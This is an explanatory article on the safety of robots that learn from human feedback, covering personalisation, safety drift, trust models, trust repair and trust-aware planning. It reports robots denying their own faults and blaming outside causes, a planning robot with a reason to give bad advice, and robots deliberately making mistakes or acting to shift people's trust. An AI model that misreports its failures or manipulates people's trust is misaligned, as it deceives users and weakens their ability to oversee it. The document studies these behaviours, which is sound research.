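# The Safety of Robots That Learn from Human Feedback

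## How robots adapt to people, and what safety asks of them

A robot that learns from human feedback changes its behaviour in response to what people do. When someone pushes its arm aside, gives it a poor rating or presses the stop button, the robot's software uses that act as evidence of how the robot should behave next time. Engineers use this kind of learning because they cannot write down in advance everything that people in a household or factory will want from a robot. The research belongs partly to machine learning and partly to human–robot interaction, the study of how people and robots behave around one another.

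Robots that learn from people are harder to make safe than software on a screen because they can hit, trap or scald someone. They are also harder to make safe than ordinary industrial robots, whose behavior stays the same, because learning may change how a robot behaves after it has passed a safety test. In addition, the people who teach a robot mostly convey what they like, which may not be what keeps them safe.

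### A robot in a kitchen

A robot with two arms and a wheeled base might work in a family's kitchen, where it clears the table, hands people cups, and often has to pass close behind someone standing at the counter. The robot's *state* is its situation as its sensors register it at a given moment, including where the cups and the people are, how fast they are moving, and how its own arms are bent. Its *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose its next action from what it senses. An action may be as small as moving the left hand two centimetres towards a cup, and the policy produces a new one many times a second.

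A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, such as plus ten for a cup in the dishwasher and minus five for a broken one. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training robots, a computer adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Anything the designer leaves out of the score has no weight in that adjustment. If the designer scores only cups and speed, training will not keep the arm away from people's faces, except where getting too close slows the work down.

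Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model* as their policy. This is a single neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" into movements. Older designs used separate programs for seeing, planning and moving, and an engineer could find the line of code that set the robot's distance from people. A single network has no such line, so the engineer has to measure the distance instead.

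People can teach the kitchen robot in several ways. In a demonstration, someone does the task or steers the robot through it, and the robot learns to copy. A physical correction is a push on the arm while it moves, as when a father nudges the gripper so that a full cup no longer passes over his laptop. A rating scores a finished piece of behaviour, sometimes only as a success or failure. Some people find it easier to choose between two behaviours, such as two ways of handing over a cup, than to rate either one. In an intervention, a person stops the robot or takes over the controls. The designers may also have set up the robot to count silence as approval, though a person who doesn't object may be content, busy or in the next room.

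These kinds overlap (pushing the robot's arm away from a toddler is both a correction and an intervention), and some people give feedback without meaning to. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a robot can learn from into four groups: deliberate feedback, slow-changing facts about the person (such as their first language), measures of how they are doing at a task, and their behaviour, even a smile after praise.

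### A speed setting, a crowded room and a resident who steps back

Andriella and colleagues also distinguish three ways a robot's behaviour can come to fit the people around it, based on who starts the change, how it happens, and how long and how widely it applies. *Customisation* is a change that the user specifies. *Adaptation*, in its general form, is the robot's own response to its surroundings and needs no model of any particular person. In *personalisation*, the robot also builds a model of one individual from what it infers about them, stores it, and keeps revising it.

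Suppose first that a resident in the kitchen customises the robot by opening a menu and setting the arm speed to "slow". She knows about the change because she made it, and the setting stays the same until she changes it again. Customisation takes effort, however, and Andriella and colleagues point out that people with little time or technical confidence may choose such settings badly or not at all.

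Now suppose the robot slows down in any crowded room. This is adaptation, since the robot starts the change and reverses it when the room empties, regardless of who was there. Such a rule relies on an assumption about the average person. It doesn't help a frail guest who would like the robot to move slowly even when the two of them are alone.

In the third case, the robot detects that one resident, Maria, steps back whenever it comes within a metre of her. It stores a preferred distance of 1.3 metres under her name and keeps to it from then on. This is personalisation, and Maria may never know about it. The robot would not personalise its behaviour for a dinner guest, because one evening provides too little data to build a lasting model.

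These cases were designed to be clear-cut, but others can overlap. If Maria says "stay further back" and the robot records this in its model of her, she started the change, as in customisation, but the robot will keep revising the result. Andriella and colleagues allow for such overlap by describing regions on a continuum, and they explicitly do not offer a strict taxonomy. Their scheme is harder to apply when a manufacturer pools the experience of a thousand kitchens and sends every robot a new policy, because the change lasts but is not specific to any one person. It fits best under adaptation in a broad sense, meaning any change a robot makes to its behaviour in response to people or circumstances. Personalisation is the part of adaptation that relies on a lasting model of one person.

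Safety depends a good deal on whether someone decided on a change and would notice it. A user who sets the speed to "fast" has made a decision, but nobody has decided anything when a stored distance shrinks by a centimetre a week. That makes it easier to miss *safety drift*, in which successive updates gradually move the robot towards behaviour that breaks a safety requirement it used to meet.

### Feeling safe and being safe

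*Physical safety* concerns actual harm. Engineers assess it with quantities they can measure, such as distance, speed and force. *Perceived safety* is how safe a person feels near the robot. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, treat it as a psychological judgement, which trust, comfort, earlier experience and mood all help to shape. (Trust here is a person's attitude that the robot will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable.)

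Physical safety and perceived safety can each exist without the other. A 2022 review, *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, gives the example of a robot that rushes at a person and turns away just before hitting them. The robot touches nobody but is still likely to cause a good deal of stress. The kitchen robot could do the same to a cook several times a day, even with excellent brakes and no recorded collisions.

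Safety engineers worry more about the opposite error, and humanoid house-cleaners in San Francisco provide a current example. Min (2026), in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, quotes a customer of the start-up Tau Robotics who found the robot's stumbling "endearing", a bit like watching a child. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, treats humanoids' clumsiness as a hazard because the machines are heavy, can fall, and may thrash about and strike people nearby while trying to get up. He would keep them well away from small children. In a study of a home robot, *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, participants reported feeling safe, one of them because the robot stood so steadily on its wheels. Those with children at home were not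 much concerned, since they expected somebody to have made the robot safe before it arrived. That expectation is reasonable, but it means their lack of concern is not evidence that the robot was safe.

Pandey and colleagues built an index that brings the two kinds of safety into one formula. It runs from 0 (high risk) to 1 (likely safe):

$$\text{index} = \left[\frac{d - (b + D_{\min})}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right]^{\rho}$$

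Here $d$ is the distance between robot and person, and $b$ is the distance the robot needs to brake as the two approach each other. $D_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed, for instance 0.46 metres, and $D_{\max}$ is a comfortable one, for instance 3.7 metres. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The exponent $\rho$ depends on the person. If the kitchen robot is 1.2 metres from a cook, closing at 0.75 metres per second, and needs about 0.28 metres to brake, the index is 0.14 with $\rho = 1$. In the same situation, it is 0.38 for a relaxed cook with $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.02 for a nervous one with $\rho = 2$.

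A robot that had to keep this index above a fixed value would therefore go closer to relaxed people than to nervous ones. But it would always have to stay farther away than the braking distance plus $D_{\min}$, where the index falls to 0 whatever $\rho$ is. So personalisation may change how much extra distance the robot keeps, but not this minimum.

That work does not yet show how such a robot would behave. In the experiment, 61 people, mostly students, either stood by or rode on a robot in a mock medical evacuation. The robot ran with $\rho$ fixed at 1, and the researchers worked out each person's value of $\rho$ afterwards from questionnaires. The participants whom the robot carried felt less safe with repeated exposure, contrary to the common assumption that people get used to robots.

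A *safety requirement* is a condition the robot must meet whatever its user prefers. Typical requirements concern collision avoidance, limits on force and an emergency stop, all of which appear in the review *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*. If the kitchen robot must stay at least half a metre from people while it carries a knife, it can keep the 1.3 metres Maria prefers, but it cannot come within 20 centimetres of her brother, even if he is comfortable with that. A requirement is someone's written judgement of what physical safety takes, and the writer can forget things. A robot could therefore meet every distance and force limit and still pour hot tea over someone's hand.

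It is not enough for a robot to meet a safety requirement nearly all the time. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that at 10,000 movements a day, a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards or social and ethical questions, including perceived safety and trust.

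### A fast loop and a slow loop

When Maria's child runs into the kitchen, the robot brakes by following its existing policy, without learning anything new. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) separates acting from learning by time scale. In a fast inner loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and acts while its make-up stays the same. In a slow outer loop, which takes hours to months, accumulated experience changes the robot itself. The paper writes the fast loop as $a_t = \pi_\tau(x_t)$, where the policy $\pi$ takes what the robot senses at moment $t$, $x_t$, and gives the action $a_t$. The subscript $\tau$ counts updates and does not change while the robot works.

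(Nguyen and colleagues use the word "state" for the robot's own make-up, and not for the situation it senses. They include the policy, the perception software, the memory, the way the robot plans tasks, and the body.)

Memory belongs on that list because a robot's behaviour around Maria can change even if the manufacturer never touches its neural network after delivery. The manufacturer could truthfully describe the network as frozen, but if the robot's policy reads from a file of preferred distances, updating that file changes how the robot behaves. The two loops can also run closer together than "hours to months" suggests, since Andriella and colleagues count immediate, real-time learning as one form of personalisation. If the robot revises Maria's preferred distance during dinner, there is little time for anyone to check the revision.

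Nguyen and colleagues define the slow loop's goal as maximizing the useful work the robot does over its lifetime, minus penalties for changing faster than anyone can verify and for losing skills it had. They treat safety as a separate constraint, so every version of the robot must lie within a set of admissible ones, however much useful work a version outside the set could do. Writing this constraint down is much easier than working out which versions belong in the set.

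Two experiments from 2026 tested the slow loop on real robots. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) used 16 two-armed robots that shared one vision-language-action model. The model was updated from the robots' own attempts and from human interventions, and it reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used 96 robots and much simpler feedback. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Success on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on robots that had not helped collect the training data. These are large gains from feedback that is easy to give, but the success rates measure whether the robots finished their tasks, not whether they did so safely.

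### Robots at work in late 2026

Most robots now in use are industrial machines that repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. Rachman and colleagues put their number at about 5 million. Humanoids are far fewer, and the counts conflict. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives Counterpoint Research's figure of more than 38,000 shipped in 2026 by the end of September, with most of the recent growth in theme parks, shops and public venues. Many humanoids that have been delivered may not be working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an industry founder's estimate for 2025 of about 20,000 installed and only a few thousand in real use. The best-documented workplace is a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, where Agility Robotics lists three of its Digit robots. They have moved more than 100,000 containers since 2024,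 but neither company has published their hourly rate or how often a person has to help. Home robots still rely heavily on people. Min reported that Tau's robots had cleaned more than 50 San Francisco homes by September, each controlled by a remote operator, and the company uses the recordings to train its models. 1X's home humanoid, NEO, did none of its tasks autonomously in a newspaper's test described by Fortune (2025). A year later it sells for $20,000 and still works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues find that most humanoid systems do not keep learning once deployed. The clearest records of robots that keep improving come from research fleets like the two above.

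Companies' announced plans go well beyond this. GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to bring in up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). According to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026), Tesla now expects to deliver its Optimus robot to outside customers around the end of 2027. It has no fleet of robots gathering data yet, and plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks. Companies can also quickly stop using robots that are already in operation. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms for its warehouses, in October 2025 (Greenawalt, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, 2025). Four months later, it added a note at the top of the article that it no longer used Blue Jay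 in its operations.

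## What trust in a robot is, and how it is modelled

People who share a room with a robot repeatedly decide whether to let it continue, watch it or take over, based partly on how much they trust it. Some adaptive robots therefore use a *trust model*, a formula or learned model that estimates a person's trust in the robot and predicts how that trust will change and what the person will do. Building a trust model requires a definition of trust, and researchers use several. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 experiments from 2018 and 2019 and found no agreed definition of trust and no accepted procedure for testing it.

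### An attitude and a behaviour

The earlier definition of trust, as an attitude people hold when they are uncertain and vulnerable, comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) and is one of the most cited. A father who lets the kitchen robot carry a full teapot past his daughter meets both conditions, since he can't be sure the gripper will hold and a spill could scald her. He would need little trust to send the robot across an empty room with an empty pot.

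Lee and See place this attitude in a chain from social psychology. What people see and hear shapes their beliefs about the robot, those beliefs shape an attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. *Reliance* is an action that can result from trust, such as letting the robot proceed instead of stepping in. Other researchers use "trust" for a later link in the chain. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), for example, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse the effects of trust with those of workload or self-confidence, which also change what people do.

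*Trustworthiness* is how reliable and safe a robot actually is at a given task. A person's trust is *calibrated* when it matches the robot's trustworthiness. Too much trust can lead to *misuse*, in which people rely on a machine when they should not. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept relying on their automatic navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust can lead to *disuse*, in which people reject a machine that would have done the job, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), a survey of trust models, therefore recommends calibrating trust rather than maximizing it.

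Calibration is hard to check because trust is usually measured as a rating and trustworthiness as a failure rate. Nobody can say whether a trust rating of five out of seven is right for a robot that succeeds nine times in ten. Researchers can check whether trust rises and falls with reliability, or whether people gain or lose by relying on the robot. In a home, they would also have to ask which tasks the robot is reliable at, because a robot that is excellent at clearing tables may be poor at noticing toddlers.

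Law and Scheutz separate trust in a robot's performance from trust in it as a social partner, which includes trust in its sincerity and respect for norms. Someone might welcome a companion robot in a nursing home but not trust it to sort pills. The models in this section deal with trust in performance.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the kitchen robot carries a pan of hot oil behind Maria while she is reading a message, and she does not stop it. A robot that records only whether someone intervenes could not distinguish this from a case where she watched the pan and decided it was safe. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and Maria's inaction reveals nothing about hers. Strictly speaking, she has not relied on the robot either, because she made no decision about it, but she is in as much danger as if she had. Lee and See also point out that operators may trust a machine and intend to use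 it, yet not do so because they lack the time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

People who generally trust machines do not necessarily watch them less closely. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

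In the other case, Maria's brother happily lets the robot carry plastic bottles but takes wine glasses out of its path. His trust has high *functional specificity*, Lee and See's term for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's different functions.

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how far people's trust in a robot carries over from one task to another. In a laboratory resembling a studio flat, 32 people watched a Fetch robot succeed or fail at two tasks, which involved either picking up objects (such as a soda bottle, a glass cup or a lemon) or driving around the room. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust that it could do other tasks. Ratings for a task they had seen and for another of the same kind differed by 0.28 points on average. When the other task was of a different kind, the gap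 was 1.78 points. In a parallel experiment with a simulated self-driving car, success at a hard manoeuvre raised trust in easy ones more than success at an easy manoeuvre raised trust in hard ones. Participants also disagreed about which tasks were hard, and some thought a lemon would be harder for the robot to pick up than a glass cup.

So a single number for the brother's trust would be too low for bottles and too high for glasses. Soh and colleagues propose modelling trust as a function that takes a description of a task and returns a level of trust. They built three versions, one based on probability theory, one on a neural network and one on both. Each learns which tasks people regard as similar, so if the robot drops a cup, predicted trust falls more for handling a glass than for driving to the door. These models predicted trust in unseen tasks better than earlier models that used one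 number for all tasks.

### Asking people and watching them

Most of the studies in Law and Scheutz's survey measured trust with questionnaires, some of them unvalidated. In a widely used one by Bonnie Muir, people rate how well they can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how much they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a seven-point scale for these four questions and averaged the answers.

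An average of this kind can hide a robot's faults. A robot that drops every glass, for instance, is perfectly predictable and would deserve full marks on Muir's first question. None of the four questions covers whether the robot might hurt someone. Soh and colleagues also found that the score reflects what people have just seen the robot do. It correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like the ones the robot had demonstrated, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in other kinds of task.

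Questionnaires also interrupt people, especially if they have to fill one in after every cup. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of trust in people's behaviour, such as how often they take over from the robot, and in their bodies. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) mentions attempts to infer trust from brain waves, the skin's electrical conductance and eye movements, but notes that the sensors can be intrusive and the signals noisy.

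In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) used only motion sensors to predict which robot motions people preferred. Fourteen people each held a beaker 16 times while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. An algorithm varied how long the arm took to arrive (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the person's body (52 to 65 centimetres), and how high it poured. From the second round on, each person said whether they preferred the latest motion or the best one so far, which gave 210 comparisons. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each choice from measurements such as the person's reaction time, where their head pointed, how much they moved, and how closely the speed of their hand matched the robot's. It predicted 84.07% of the choices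 correctly.

That figure probably overstates how well the method works. To enlarge a small data set, the researchers added 630 synthetic samples and labelled each by a majority vote of its five nearest real neighbours. They describe this step before the split into training and test data, so the classifier was probably tested partly on synthetic samples that closely resembled its training examples. The classifier also predicted which of two motions a person preferred, but a person can prefer one and distrust both, or choose the faster one to finish sooner. Participants did not consistently favour smoother movements, and Campagna and colleagues suggest that participants may have found them slow.

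More attention to the task tended to go with preferring the new motion for participant 6 but with rejecting it for participant 14. A robot that learned to interpret attention from one of them would misread the other, so it would need feedback from each person before it could rely on that person's attention instead.

### How trust rises and falls

A questionnaire measures trust at one moment, but a robot must predict how its next success or failure will change that trust. Guo and Yang use three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends heavily on its level a moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same machine.

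An influential early model, OPTIMo, dates from 2015. It treats trust as a hidden number that the robot cannot observe but can estimate from its own performance and from what the person does. The model of Chen and colleagues has the same basic form, known as linear Gaussian. If $\theta_t$ is a person's trust at step $t$, on a scale from 1 to 7, and $e$ is what happens next, then

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(a_e\,\theta_t + c_e,\ \sigma_e).$$

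The symbol $\mathcal{N}$ stands for a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the given average and spread. The new level of trust therefore falls somewhere around $a_e\theta_t + c_e$. Each kind of event has its own pair of numbers $a_e$ and $c_e$, so a broken glass can have a different effect from a dropped bottle. A second equation treats the person's questionnaire score as the true value plus random error:

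$$\theta^M_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_t,\ \sigma^2).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a_e = 0.5$ and $c_e = 1$ for a broken glass. Trust of 6 would then fall to about 4, while trust of 3 would fall only to about 2.5.

Chen and colleagues estimated the real values using data from 222 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a robot arm clearing a table of three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. As the arm moved towards each object, they chose either to let it continue or to pick up the object themselves, and then answered Muir's questions again. Their trust rose when they let the robot continue and it succeeded, and fell when it failed. Their trust stayed level or dropped slightly when they intervened. As in the illustration, people with more trust lost more of it after a failure.

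In this model, a given event always has the same effect at a given level of trust, whether it happens on the first day or the hundredth. Guo and Yang's model makes experience count. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each value between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers set its shape. The first, $\alpha$, is a running total of good experiences and the second, $\beta$, a running total of bad ones. The model's best estimate of trust is the share of good experience in the whole:

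$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

A success adds a fixed amount $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds a fixed amount $w^f$ to $\beta$. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, set these to 10 and 20 for a simulation. (The update rule as printed there has the labels for success and failure the wrong way round, but the text makes the meaning clear and the 2020 paper has them right.) One of their simulated people starts with $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 50$. A single failure followed by four successes then gives:

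| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 100 | 70 | 0.59 |
| First success | 110 | 70 | 0.61 |
| Second success | 120 | 70 | 0.63 |
| Third success | 130 | 70 | 0.65 |
| Fourth success | 140 | 70 | 0.67 |

It takes four successes to undo one failure, even though a failure counts only twice as much as a success. A failure adds 20 units of bad experience, and trust of 0.67 requires twice as much good experience as bad, so the robot needs 40 units of good experience, or four successes, to restore it. A robot that succeeded 80% of the time would keep this person's trust at 0.67 indefinitely.

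More generally, if the robot succeeds with a constant probability $r$, trust in the model settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}.$$

With equal weights, this is $r$. With weights of 10 for successes and 20 for failures, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.82, and one that succeeds half the time ends up with 0.33. If trust on this scale means the expected chance of success, people who weigh failures more heavily will underestimate the robot, which may be good for safety.

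More worryingly, the model predicts that after long experience with a robot, people's trust will fall slowly if the robot gets worse. Suppose a family has used the robot for months and the totals have reached $\alpha = 1000$ and $\beta = 500$. Trust is again 0.67, but one failure now lowers it by less than 0.01. If an update then made the robot fail half the time, trust would still be at 0.64 after ten more tasks, although it would eventually settle at 0.33. Guo and Yang assume that a robot's ability stays constant, and list this as a limitation. That assumption fails for robots that learn, and none of these studies measured how quickly people notice that a familiar robot has got worse.

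Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people, who watched for threats with the help of four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The drones' detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After ten training trials, and with a new trust report every tenth trial, the model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of OPTIMo had an error of 0.139, but Guo and Yang had removed its information about people's interventions so that all the models used the same data.

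The average also hides people whom the model fits badly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the three regularities, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people almost always reported very low trust. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also found three types among people working with an automated threat detector. But Guo and Yang's 2020 study used the size of the model's error as one of its two sorting measures, so "oscillator" partly means someone the model could not predict.

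### Explanations, apologies and denials

In both models, only events in the task change trust. But a robot can also try to win back trust by talking about its failures, which researchers call *trust repair*. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people assemble puzzles with a real one-armed robot programmed to fail in three of six rounds. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or missed a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after a faultless first round and 5.69 after the first failure.

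Afterwards the robot said nothing, apologised vaguely for something that might have gone wrong, or explained exactly what had happened and, where possible, corrected it. After a misplaced or missed piece, people trusted the robot more if it spoke than if it stayed silent, rating it as more reliable and competent even when the apology contained no information about the fault. After a freeze, the researchers found no significant difference between speaking and staying silent. They also found no significant difference between the vague apology and the accurate explanation with its correction.

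Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four messages. Their online participants sorted medicines in an imaginary hospital and decided, in each of 60 trials, whether to send a robot to deliver them or to steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it went alone. After a failure it gave a short explanation ("I mixed up the room numbers"), a longer one that also described a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient. The researchers analysed data from 16 people with a model in which trust is either high or low and the robot has to infer which. They estimated these probabilities for a person's trust after a failure:

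| Robot's message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |

Of the messages, denial was best at preserving high trust and the long explanation was best at restoring low trust. A plain success restored low trust more often than any message did, with a probability of 0.21. These estimates are rough, because even if all 16 people had sent the robot every time, they would have seen only about 240 failures in total, or about 60 for each message. Every failure also came with a message, so the experiment did not test whether any message works better than silence.

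Other experiments found denial less effective. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work in which denial did worse than no repair at all in some conditions, and reports that apologies, explanations and promises work less well as failures accumulate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an earlier study in which no strategy restored trust to its original level after repeated failures, and another in which the most effective explanation blamed outside causes. This last result may explain part of the conflict between the findings on denial, since the delivery robot's denials also blamed an outside cause.

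Preserving trust may not have been good for the participants. Mangalindan and colleagues gave them 50 points when the robot delivered successfully, took away 100 when it failed, and gave 30 for every delivery they made themselves. Sending a robot that succeeds 75% of the time earned 12.5 points on average. On points alone, people should have sent it only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time. Yet in the high-trust state they sent it on all of the simple deliveries and 91% of the complicated ones. Steering took effort that the points did not reflect, so some of them may have thought the loss worthwhile. Still, the message that best preserved trust also kept people choosing the option that earned fewer points. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, because it would be deceptive.

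### From trust to action

To be of use to a robot, a trust model must also connect trust with what people do. Chen and colleagues do this in two steps. They first turn trust into a belief $b$, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a particular object $j$:

$$b = S(\gamma_j\,\theta_t + \eta_j), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $S$ is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ differ from object to object, so the same overall trust can go with strong confidence about bottles and weak confidence about glasses. The probability that the person lets the robot continue then depends on what they stand to gain or lose:

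$$P = S\big(b\,r^{S}_j + (1-b)\,r^{F}_j\big).$$

Here $r^S_j$ is the reward if the robot succeeds and $r^F_j$ is the reward if it fails. In the table-clearing task, the rewards were 1 for success and 0 for failure with a bottle, and 3 and −9 with the wine glass. The reward for an intervention was always 0.

If someone thinks the robot has a 70% chance of success with either object, the formula gives a 67% chance that they let it take the bottle, but only a 35% chance that they let it take the glass. Maria's brother could therefore have the same confidence in the robot with both objects and still protect the glasses, because breaking one is worse. An observer could not tell from his behaviour alone whether he doubts the robot's grip or is fond of the glasses.

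When a robot gives advice, the modeller also has to decide what people do when they don't follow it. Guo, Shi and Yang compare two assumptions in a simulated search of 15 sites. A robot scans each site for threats and recommends either that its human partner wear heavy protective gear or that they go without. In both versions, the probability that the person follows the advice equals their trust. Under the *disuse* assumption, a person who doesn't follow it ignores the robot and uses their own judgement. Under the *reverse psychology* assumption, they do the opposite of what it recommends. (Disuse here means ignoring any advice, good or bad, which is broader than Lee and See's sense of rejecting a capable machine.)

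The difference matters most when trust is low. Suppose trust is 0.33, the robot recommends the gear, and the person estimates the danger at 30% from their own information. In the simulation, a person using their own judgement wears the gear with a probability equal to that estimate. Under disuse, the chance that they wear it is 0.33 plus 30% of the remaining 0.67, or about 53%. Under reverse psychology, it is 33%, but it would rise to 67% if the robot advised against the gear. This gives a robot that plans ahead a reason to offer bad advice.

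The study was a simulation, so it did not test either assumption against people's behaviour. Its evidence for reverse psychology comes from research on how people deal with one another. A teenager might step closer because the robot has asked him to stand back, but a designer would want stronger evidence than a plausible example before including that behaviour in a model of the whole family.

### How much behaviour reveals about trust

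Chen and colleagues checked whether trust helps to predict behaviour. They compared their model with a simpler one in which a person's belief about each object stays the same whatever the robot does. The model with trust had a higher *log-likelihood* (−153.37, against −156.40 for the one without), which means it made the observed data more probable.

This improvement is small, and the model with trust had more freedom to fit the data. It uses two constants for each kind of object (bottles, can and glass) where the simpler model uses one, so it has three extra. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule of thumb, deducts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra constant, which reduces the gain from 3.03 to roughly 0.03. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both models to the large differences between people. Their data suggest that people with higher trust intervene less, especially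 with the glass, but knowing someone's trust would not have helped much in predicting what they did next.

Inferring trust from behaviour is harder still. Suppose a robot in the delivery experiment starts with a 50% probability that a worker's trust is high rather than low, and she then sends it on a complicated delivery. People with high trust did this 91% of the time and people with low trust 46% of the time, so the probability that her trust is high rises to 66%. If she steers the robot herself, the probability falls from 50% to 14%. In this model, then, sending the robot is weak evidence of high trust, while steering it is fairly strong evidence of low trust.

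Someone taking control of the robot can still be a misleading sign of low trust. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that when a person with high trust steers the robot, their trust becomes low with a probability of 0.86, and the researchers suggest that manual control reinforces a lack of confidence. But their model hardly allows for people who trust the robot and steer it anyway, perhaps because they enjoy it, so it may count a change of mood as a loss of trust. The model's trust estimates did rise with people's own ratings from 1 to 10, at least after the researchers averaged both over three trials.

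How often people intervene also depends on what the robot is doing. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, people intervened 31% less often over the wine glass when the robot left the glass until last than when it started with the glass, but average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two groups. Law and Scheutz still list this experiment in their survey as showing higher trust, because they treat rare intervention as the measure of trust.

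Distraction weakens the evidence further. Imagine that the delivery robot leaves by default unless the worker stops it, and that half the time she is too busy counting pills to look up. If it leaves on a complicated delivery, the probability that her trust is high should then rise from 50% to only 57%. A robot that ignores distraction would still calculate 66%, and it would make the same mistake on every trip. To correct this, it would have to estimate whether she was looking, and Campagna and colleagues' results suggest that even a look can mean different things in different people.

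The robot can also ask people how much they trust it. In Guo and Yang's drone data, the average error in predicted trust was 0.085 when people reported their trust every 25 trials and 0.059 when they reported it every second trial. A kitchen robot that asked at the higher rate would question the user after every second cup.

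## Robots that plan to raise or lower trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can also choose actions to change it. It might do easy jobs first to raise trust, or deliberately make mistakes so that the person watches it more closely. In most of this research, the designers give the robot a trust model and a score to maximize, and the robot influences people when doing so raises its score, without being told to.

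### Planning with a hidden state

Chen and colleagues built such a planner around the trust equations described earlier. In their table-clearing task, with its three bottles, can of fish and wine glass, the team scores these points for each object:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

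The penalties differ because a sealed bottle survives a fall, a dropped can spills fish on the floor, and a dropped glass breaks. If the robot succeeds with the glass with probability $p$, letting it continue earns, on average,

$$3p - 9(1-p) = 12p - 9.$$

Intervening earns 0 points, so the two choices are equally good when $p = 0.75$. A person who wants the highest score should leave the glass to the robot only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. The break-even rate is 67% for the can and zero for a bottle, since dropping a bottle loses no points.

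The robot has a harder problem because the best object to reach for depends on the person's trust. It can see which objects are left on the table, but it has to infer how much the person trusts it. Engineers describe such problems as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a model of step-by-step decisions in which each action earns a reward and changes the state with certain probabilities, but the decision-maker cannot see the whole state.

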